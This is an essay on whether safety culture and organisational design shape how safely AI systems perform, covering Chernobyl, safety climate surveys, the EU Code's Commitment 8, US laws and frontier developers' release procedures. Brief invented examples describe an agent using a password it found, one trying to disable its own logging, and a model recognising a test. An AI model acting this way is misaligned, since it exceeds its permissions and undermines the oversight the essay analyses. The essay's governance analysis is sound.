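# Safety culture and organisational design: do they decide how safely AI systems perform in practice?

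## The claim and the terms it uses

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety when it competes with other aims, such as speed or profit. Organisational design is the organisation's formal structure: who makes decisions, who reports to whom, who can stop work, and how information and rewards flow. Both ideas have a long history in nuclear power, aviation and other industries where a single accident can kill many people. Researchers and lawmakers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) because they reason that how safely an AI system performs in practice depends partly on the organisation that builds and runs it, so better software may not be enough.

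People put this claim at quite different strengths. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, started from the plain fact that a human organisation deploys every AI system. He concluded that in high-risk uses the people and the software together must work as a high-reliability organisation, meaning one that runs a hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is more confident: "Organizations with a strong safety culture can successfully avoid catastrophes." Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, come at it from the pessimistic side. They argue that an AI company can complete every one of its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens inside those procedures. (Their title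 borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of warning signs as ordinary because nothing bad has followed yet.)

A reader could accept the first of these and doubt the other two. Telling them apart takes some definitions.

Technical safety covers the measures that developers build into or around an AI model: training methods, tests, filters, monitoring software and limits on access. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical list. Developers train a model towards the behaviour they want, score it on benchmarks, and have people try to provoke it into misbehaving (red teaming). They also add filters that check for unsafe behaviour, and they monitor the model after release.

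Kroll and colleagues accept that this work is necessary, but object that it concerns components, and accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. One of their examples is a health-care model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients and used each patient's costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A filter on the model's output would probably not have caught this, because the mistake was in choosing what to predict. The case also counts somewhat against attributing everything to culture, since the developers were explicitly worried about bias and still missed it.

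### Chernobyl and the origin of "safety culture"

The term "safety culture" dates from the aftermath of Chernobyl, the Soviet plant where an accident destroyed a reactor on 26 April 1986. That August, experts met in Vienna to hear the Soviet account of the accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term in its report on the meeting and left its meaning open.

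Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined safety culture as the combination of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that makes nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the agency had dropped the reference to nuclear plants but otherwise barely changed the wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces. The group insisted that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. It also expected managers to respond to the definition with "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

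The Soviet account of 1986 put nearly all the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators. The IAEA advisory group's second report on it, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), moved the emphasis to the reactor's design, particularly its control rods. Control rods slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. At Chernobyl, each of the main rods also had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, with water beneath it when the rod was fully out. As the rod dropped, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore raise power at first, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

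The fault was clearly technical, but staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered it in 1983. Nobody corrected the rods, compensated for the fault, or made sure that other plants understood the warning. So the advisory group could shift the blame towards the hardware and still write that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture", at the plant and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated reactors.

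This diagnosis is circular if safety culture means whatever makes safety issues get the attention they deserve. Every warning that an organisation neglects then shows a lack of safety culture by definition, so the term describes the accident without explaining it. To explain an accident by safety culture, someone has to measure the culture separately from the accident, preferably beforehand.

### Culture, design and climate

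The 1991 definition is also very wide. The advisory group called safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural", and as part of it asked for clear reporting lines, written duties, and independent internal units that scrutinise safety and report to senior management, all of which are matters of organisational design. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) separates safety culture from organisational design. It follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who asks managers for an effective control structure, a safety information system and a strong safety culture.

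The narrower usage is more helpful, because a company can have good design without good culture, or the reverse. It can quickly give a safety officer a veto, but the veto will do little if nobody brings that officer bad news. Kroll and colleagues describe the opposite failure. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. If it has to argue the point again each time, the objector is allowed to speak but has little power to change the outcome.

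Values and habits are hard to observe, so researchers usually ask staff about them. Safety climate is what staff say, when surveyed, about how their organisation treats safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980, with a 40-item questionnaire that he tested in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, quote his definition of it as the "molar and unified set of cognitions" that workers hold about the safety aspects of their organisation. "Molar" means that the overall picture counts more than any single rule or machine. *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan's Hospitals* lists the eight topics Zohar's questions covered, which include management's attitude to safety, the importance of safety training, how the required pace of work affects safety, whether safe conduct affects promotion,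 and the status of the safety officer. An AI company could ask its engineers nearly the same questions.

Griffin and Curcuruto treat climate as a snapshot of the surface and culture as the assumptions underneath, and they note that many studies of "safety culture" use climate surveys. These surveys record what employees believe about their employer and are willing to say, which may not match what the employer does under pressure.

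### Terms particular to AI

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on AI transparency, applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish what the law calls a frontier AI framework. The more common name is safety framework, meaning a frontier developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The law includes organisation in its description of these frameworks as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 companies' documents, scores risk culture separately.

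An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, with limited human direction. A coding agent, for instance, may read a bug report, change the software, run the tests and release the result while its user is away. When nobody is watching each step, safety depends a lot on who set the agent's permissions and who reads the alerts.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows why the organisation could matter even when the technology is the same. Suppose an AI system produces 100 hazardous events a year, such as attempts by an agent to delete data it should leave alone, and monitoring software flags 90% of them. Two companies run this system with the same monitor. Staff at one act on 95% of the flags, while staff at the other act on 50% because they are busy or have learned that nobody thanks them for stopping work.

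If *d* is the share of events that the monitor flags and *a* is the share of flags that staff act on, the number of unhandled events per 100 is 100 × (1 − *d* × *a*).

| Monitor flags | Staff act on | Events unhandled per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 14.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 55 |
| 99% | 50% | 50.5 |
| 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 55% | 50.5 |

The slower company has nearly four times as many unhandled events with identical technology. A monitor that flags 99% of events would only reduce the number from 55 to 50.5, and a perfect monitor would still leave 50. Getting staff to act on 55% of flags instead of 50% would achieve the same reduction as the 99% monitor.

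None of this makes organisation more important than technology in general. The share of events handled is the share the monitor catches multiplied by the share of flags staff act on, so it can't exceed the smaller of the two. If a monitor catches only half the events, diligent staff who act on 95% of its flags still leave 52.5% of events unhandled. The result also depends heavily on the 50%, which is made up. We would need evidence to know whether real companies differ by anything like that much.

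The calculation also assumes that every event is equally harmful, that staff are no more likely to act on a serious flag than on a trivial one, that acting on a flag always works, and that nobody notices an event the monitor misses. It also assumes that both companies face the same 100 events, although a company that rushes its releases might well produce more.

The least realistic assumption is that there are no false alarms. Dietterich gives figures from police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms were false. If the invented monitor had the same error rate, it would produce more than 900 wrong flags along with its 90 correct ones. If staff ignored half of those flags, the cause might be a poor safety culture or just a poor monitor. Detection and response are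 also not really independent, because the usual way to catch more true cases is to lower the alarm threshold, which produces more false alarms.

Dietterich used the police figures to compare two settings for face recognition. A police force at a public event could have people check every alarm and look for patterns in the errors, but an officer in an armed confrontation, with the system running on a body camera, could not. Dietterich said he did not know the details of South Wales's procedures, so his argument is about what is feasible, not how well the system performs in either setting. It is still a good argument, and it implies that organisation plays a role before anyone responds to an alarm, in the decision about where to use the system.

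Taking staff out of the loop is sometimes the right fix, because software that blocks the action itself raises the response rate to 100%. After Chernobyl, the Soviet side told the IAEA's advisory group, the plants barred operators from bypassing the emergency protection system while the reactor was running and put the bypass behind a two-key lock. A lock works even when people are tired or hurried, but people still have to decide to install it and control the keys. With AI systems, automatic blocking that stops legitimate work a few times a day will create pressure to loosen it, and the outcome will again depend on who has the authority to say no.

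### Three versions of the claim

The claim that organisation matters for AI safety is really at least three claims:

1. Organisation affects whether technical safeguards work.
2. Differences in culture and design explain differences in safety between companies.
3. Changing culture or design deliberately makes AI systems safer.

The claim about safeguards is the easiest to support, because it needs only a few well-documented cases that show how an organisation let an existing safeguard or warning fail. The control rods at Chernobyl are one such case. Barkett and colleagues argue from three others (the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX), and note that their cases establish how such drift works, "not how often" it ends in failure. Few people would deny this claim outright, and it could be true even if organisation makes only a small difference most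 of the time.

Explaining differences between companies requires a comparison that includes organisations that had no accident. Chernobyl alone cannot provide that explanation, because a weakness that all Soviet plants shared cannot explain why this one blew up. The advisory group assumed that practices at the plant were typical of Soviet nuclear plants, and a Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, cited psychological studies that found the plant's staff no better and no worse than those elsewhere. Comparing Soviet plants with Western ones would not isolate the effect of culture, because the reactors also differed. Reactor type is then a confounder, a third factor that affects the outcome and either affects the supposed cause or varies with it. A confounder can make two things look linked when neither causes the other. Among AI companies, the obvious confounder is money. A rich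 company can afford both a large safety team and better monitoring software, so if its systems cause fewer incidents, it is hard to know which to credit.

Even a clean comparison would not show what happens when a company deliberately changes its culture or design. Testing that requires making the change, ideally in some places and not in others, and then measuring how the AI systems behave. Counting new policies or happier survey answers would not be enough. Kroll and colleagues write that elements of a safety culture "are not deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects", and they give the example of the devil's advocate, someone assigned to disagree with the group. Experiments have found that this does little when the dissent is not authentic or when colleagues treat it as a formality.

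Recommendations nearly always need this last claim, whatever evidence comes before them. Barkett and colleagues, for example, go on from their three disasters to propose that safety teams at AI companies report through managers who have no release deadline to meet, with the power to halt a release. That may well be good advice, but histories of disasters cannot show that it works. (Strictly, deliberate change could help even if companies hardly differed today, since they might all share the same fault. There would then be no differences to explain and still something to fix.)

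The available evidence covers the three unevenly. Theories and accident investigations are mostly about whether safeguards work. Climate surveys and outside ratings compare organisations, while trials in hospitals and experiments with teams of AI agents deliberately change something and measure the result. Laws, standards and company frameworks record what organisations must do or have promised, and incidents and employees' accounts show part of what happens inside the frontier developers.

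## What laws, standards and company frameworks require

A rule about how a company organises itself may require the company to describe an arrangement (say, that a risk officer approves every release), to put the arrangement in place, or to have someone check that it works. Descriptions are easy to write and anyone can read them, but only a check produces evidence of how the company behaves. Few of the rules that now apply to AI companies require an outside check.

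### Where the provisions came from

AI companies first wrote some of these rules for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and promised to appoint an officer to carry it out. Such frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI. The rules also draw on older industries. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report on interpreting the EU's provisions on responsibility and culture, relates them to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

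The stated reasons for these requirements are mostly about incentives and information. The EU's Code of Practice says safety staff need enough independence "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking". It also says companies must record information before anything goes wrong, because the facts that explain an incident are often scattered, and some may have disappeared by the time anyone looks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes very nearly the problem that safety culture is meant to solve. It says the company publishes safety goals because the work needs several parts of the company to cooperate and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

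These are sensible reasons to expect the measures to help, but they are not data on whether companies that adopt the measures end up with safer models.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, severe risks that the most capable models pose to a whole society), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, also covers culture, which these obligations leave out. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code.

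The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Its glossary lists governance as a kind of risk mitigation, alongside safety and security measures. Commitment 8 is about people.

Under Measure 8.1, signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The drafters distinguish four responsibilities, and they presume that a large company has complied if it assigns them like this:

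| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Executives who also run research or product development, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who runs neither research nor product development |
| Assurance (telling the board whether the other arrangements are adequate) | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help "as appropriate" |

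The restriction on the monitoring executive matters most. Someone with a product to ship has a reason to find the risk acceptable, so the drafters want the monitoring done by someone without that incentive. Barkett and colleagues proposed much the same separation. They also wanted the monitoring executive to have a veto, but Commitment 8 does not grant one, so a company could follow the table exactly and still overrule that executive every time.

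Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power matters because testing a large model takes a lot of it. A safety team that has to wait for it behind the product teams will test less, whatever its place on the organisation chart.

Culture itself is the subject of Measure 8.3. Signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people responsible for risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The drafters give seven examples of indicators:

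- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
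- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

These are examples joined by "and/or", so no single one is compulsory. The survey is essentially a safety climate survey like Zohar's, but the drafters set no pass mark and do not ask companies to publish the results. The indicator about reporting channels is hard to interpret because forty reports a year might come from a healthy company where people speak up or from one with many problems, and a year without reports might mean that staff are content or that they are afraid. How the company responds to reports is more informative than how many it gets.

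Measure 8.1 imposes a duty to act, and Measure 1.1 adds a duty to describe that action in the safety framework. The assurance role also adds a check, though usually an internal one. Measure 8.2 imposes a duty to act, overseen by the company's own management. Measure 8.3 also imposes a duty, but it is so flexible that a breach would be hard to prove unless the company retaliated openly.

### Three lines of defence, in one release

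Measure 8.1 is based on a structure that predates the Code. Risk managers call it the three lines of defence: the teams that own a risk, a separate risk function that supports and monitors them, and an independent internal audit. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied it to AI companies.

1. A company wants to release a coding agent. The head of product owns the risk. Her engineers run 300 trials, and in six of them the agent uses a password it has come across in a file and had no business using. They add a safeguard, run another 300 trials and see the behaviour once. She proposes to release the agent.
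2. The risk function, under an executive with no products to ship, looks at the same results and is less impressed. If the agent still misbehaved in 1 run out of 100, a batch of 300 trials would show one failure or none about a fifth of the time. The risk function asks for 3,000 more trials and tells the chief executive and the board's risk committee that it does not yet support the release.
3. Internal audit does not judge the agent. Some months later it picks this release as part of a sample and checks what people did. Did anyone run the 3,000 trials? Did somebody change the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results? Did the risk function's objection reach the board in its original form? The head of audit reports the answers to the board, without going through the chief executive.

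The arrangement is good at catching hidden shortcuts, because each group has to deceive another to get away with them. It helps less with open disagreement. If the head of product and the risk executive cannot agree, the chief executive decides, and the lines of defence ensure only that the decision is informed. The Code requires a company to reduce a risk it has judged unacceptable and then reassess it, but each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

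Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that auditors could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also cautioned that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. Recognising one is hard in AI, where even specialists disagree about which tests are meaningful.

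Many developers would have to build an internal audit function almost from scratch. Schuett observed in a 2022 paper that most big technology companies had internal audit teams, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. Medium-sized research labs usually had no such team. The Code does not require companies to set up an internal audit function. As *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out, a signatory must assign and document responsibility for assurance, but it can choose who provides the assurance and how.

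### Who has signed, and who enforces

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many signatories make smaller models that this chapter does not cover, and its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

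The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents, gain access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their obligations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that requests had covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office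 Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). She did not mention culture or the allocation of responsibility. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed security incidents that summer, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

Safety culture is unlikely to be an early priority for the EU AI Office because it has so few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The chapter's drafters had wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

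The Commission acted more quickly on their whistleblowing proposal. In July 2025 they recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, and by the end of November the Commission had opened one. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, anonymously if they like (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The channel may matter more for enforcing Measure 8.3 than any request for documents, because an employee can tell the Office that a company ignored a report, which the company's policy wouldn't show.

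### American laws and international standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four parts, of which "Govern" underlies the rest. Under Govern, an organisation documents roles and lines of communication, its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and its policies foster a "safety-first mindset". NIST's companion playbook notes that organisations in some industries use the three lines of defence, but that small organisations may find them impractical.

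ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers management systems for AI. It requires top management to assign responsibilities, and the organisation to give staff a way to report concerns and to carry out internal audits at planned intervals. A company that wants a certificate also needs an audit by an outside body. This is the nearest thing in the field to a routine outside check on how companies are organised, but the auditor certifies only that the management system meets the standard, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

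California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but does not address safety culture. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its own procedures. It must then comply with that framework or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, to reduce the risk of a violation.

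California's provisions on staff are more concrete. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who disclose a serious danger, but the protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who finds the same problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass reports and the company's responses to officers and directors every quarter. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates, which create a dated record of whether anybody acted.

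New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble the Californian law, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The Act has no whistleblower section. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, the initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

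The EU requires incident reports to eventually include an analysis of root causes, from which a regulator might learn about the organisation. But it frames that analysis around the model's outputs, what led to them, and any failure of the safeguards. It also asks for the chain of events, so a company could mention that a manager had dismissed a warning two weeks earlier, but it could also leave this out and still submit a report that looks complete.

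| Provision | Describe | Do | Have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code 8.1, responsibilities | Yes | Yes | Internally; from outside "as appropriate" |
| EU Code 8.2, resources | No | Yes | By the company's own management bodies |
| EU Code 8.3, risk culture | No | Yes, by means the company chooses | No |
| NIST, Govern | Yes | Yes, but voluntary | Periodic internal review |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes, but voluntary | Internal audit; outside audit for a certificate |
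| SB 53, internal governance | Yes, publicly | Yes, as published | Only if the company's framework provides for it |
| SB 53, whistleblowers | No | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act, framework and incidents | Yes, publicly | Yes | No |

The last column covers checks that happen without any suspicion of a breach. A regulator can also investigate a suspected breach of any of the legal duties.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats organisational measures such as clear responsibilities and incident reporting as part of ordinary risk management. It also notes that most risk management by AI developers is still voluntary, and that evidence of how well the measures work in practice is limited.

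### Who decides on a release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, contains unusually specific procedures. Every three to six months, the company's specialists write a Risk Report covering its deployed models and some internal ones. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions between reports.

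Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors but has no financial stake in it, normally hear about a Risk Report after it has been approved. They must approve the report themselves when a decision rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks its competitors already create. This exception is well chosen, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument the most tempting.

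The officer appears able to block a release by withholding approval, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive. The same officer oversees the policy's implementation, interprets it and receives reports of violations. In terms of the three lines, one person does much of both the monitoring and the deciding. Anthropic has partly allowed for this. Staff can report anonymously to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and a report about the officer also goes to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, and at least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions.

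Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer assesses whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Outside review of a Risk Report is required only when the report covers models capable of automating AI research and its public version omits too much for readers to judge it. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

According to GovAI, the RSP used to contain a stricter rule, which committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced this rule with plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it says it can't follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused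 while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It still promises to delay if it has a significant lead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards, and an update in April added that it might pause in other circumstances.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. His objections and Anthropic's argument about competitors are both serious, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promises in 2023.

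The revision's effect on organisational design is clearer than whether it was justified. Under the old rule, an employee who wanted to stop a release could point to a condition that the company had not met. Now the employee has to persuade the chief executive and the officer that their overall judgement of the risk is wrong. Like the junior pilot in Kroll and colleagues' example, the employee has little settled in advance to rely on. With fewer fixed conditions in the text, more depends on who holds the two jobs and how they respond to bad news.

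Other developers divide the decision differently. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a corporate governance body judges the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to release. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team approves a model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. In its Risk Management Framework, xAI assigns employees as "risk owners" for particular dangers. Companies revise these texts often (Anthropic did so four times between April and July 2026), so the date of each version matters.

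| Company and version | Who decides | Who can block or reverse | How staff raise concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them, it seems; board and trust in some cases | Anonymous reports to the officer or another executive |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Company-wide policy on raising concerns |
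| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A governance body, such as an internal safety council | The same body | No separate channel in the framework |
| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | The same team | No separate channel in the framework |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not named | Not named | Protection for staff who go to government agencies |

All five companies describe a procedure and promise to follow it. Anthropic's yearly review is the clearest promise in the table to have an outsider check the procedure. The frameworks contain little about whom safety staff report to day to day. This may matter more than who signs the final approval, because a manager who controls someone's pay and promotion can discourage an objection before it reaches a committee. The EU Code is stricter on this than the companies' own texts because it separates the executive in charge of monitoring from research and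 product. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

### What a written rule is evidence of

A company's documents are decent evidence of what it intends and good evidence of what it owes. Written policies also let anyone track changes, for example by comparing the 2023 RSP with the 2026 version to see which promise was removed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes each measure in a draft of the Code and collects relevant passages from companies' public documents. A match shows that a company has already written down something like what the Code requires.

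A written safety framework doesn't show that anyone follows it. The two invented companies with identical monitors could also have identical frameworks and differ in whether they follow them. A company with a thin framework might still have engineers who stop work whenever something looks wrong.

Regulators share this problem with outsiders. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies limited visibility into how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers make consequential decisions about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is slightly too strong for signatories to the Code, who must track "key decisions" about systemic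 risk and show them to the AI Office on request. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and the company chooses which decisions count as key.

As Martino Lena mentions, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier developers, which would be a more direct remedy. Inspectors on site could see whether the risk executive ever prevails when others disagree.

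## Theories of how organisations prevent or cause accidents

An inspector inside an AI company would still need to know what to look for, and theories of accidents differ on this. Suppose the company has released ten models without a serious accident. Researchers who admired the safety of aircraft carriers would examine how its staff respond to small mistakes. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied nuclear plants, would have attributed much of the record to luck. Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle suggests that the record is itself a hazard, because someone will cite it to justify approving the eleventh release. Nancy Leveson would ask who controls the system and whether their beliefs about it are true.

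### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that would be expected to have disasters but had not had any. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Earlier research had generally concluded that most organisations doing such work would "fail spectacularly at some point", as Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts put it in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Roberts proposed that an organisation should count as an exception if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not.

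Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise this research in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), but describe some of its findings. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and even the most junior sailor can abort a landing.

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the case studies into five principles. The AI examples here are invented.

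- Preoccupation with failure: staff study every small error and near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not), and a long quiet spell makes them suspect that they are missing something. At an AI company, someone investigates an agent that tried to switch off its own logging, even though it failed.
- Reluctance to simplify: people with different training interpret the same event, and the organisation expects them to disagree. One engineer files some odd test answers as a formatting bug, and another team checks whether the model had recognised the test.
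- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always knows what the system is doing now. It watches what the agents do each hour and does not rely on an evaluation from before the release.
- Commitment to resilience: teams practise handling surprises. Staff rehearse withdrawing a model at short notice, including from customers whose own software depends on it.
- Deference to expertise: decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank, and anyone can halt operations. A contractor who has spent a month testing a model on biology questions can hold up its release.

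If this theory is right, two AI companies with the same technology can have very different accident records, and the company with the worse record can improve it by adopting the other's habits.

The weakness of this research is that the researchers picked organisations for their good records and then described what those organisations did. That cannot show which practices produced the records, or whether organisations with bad records did the same things. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same field, includes a story about an officer who inspected a gun drill and asked what one step was for. Nobody knew until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man was holding the horses, which were no longer used. High-reliability organisations probably also have practices that no longer serve a purpose, and a company that copies their practices will copy those too.

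The Berkeley group also studied particular units, such as flight operations, that may not have represented the whole ship. An AI company could likewise have an excellent safety team but weaker safety practices elsewhere.

### Normal accidents

Perrow had reached a much gloomier view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that complex interactions and tight coupling together make some accidents unavoidable. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators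 acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

Suppose, for example, that a company uses one AI agent to cancel passwords unused for 60 days and another to restore any service that stops. The backup system logs in only once a quarter, so the first agent cancels its password. The backup stops, and the second agent restores it by reversing all of that morning's changes, including a security fix. The whole sequence takes four minutes, and both agents do what their designers intended.

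Perrow argues that adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Reorganising a system also has drawbacks. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising a system loosens the coupling but makes it more complex, and centralising it does the reverse. For example, if a hundred banks relied on one AI model, a bad update would reach all of them at once, but if each bank had its own, nobody could foresee how the hundred models would affect each other.

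*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises an argument by Maas (2018) that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is complex, opaque and fast, because its designers have aims besides safety, and because developers are racing each other. On this theory, even well-run AI companies will have serious accidents. If so, the most important decisions are what to build and how to connect it. Perrow thought that society should abandon some systems, including existing nuclear plants.

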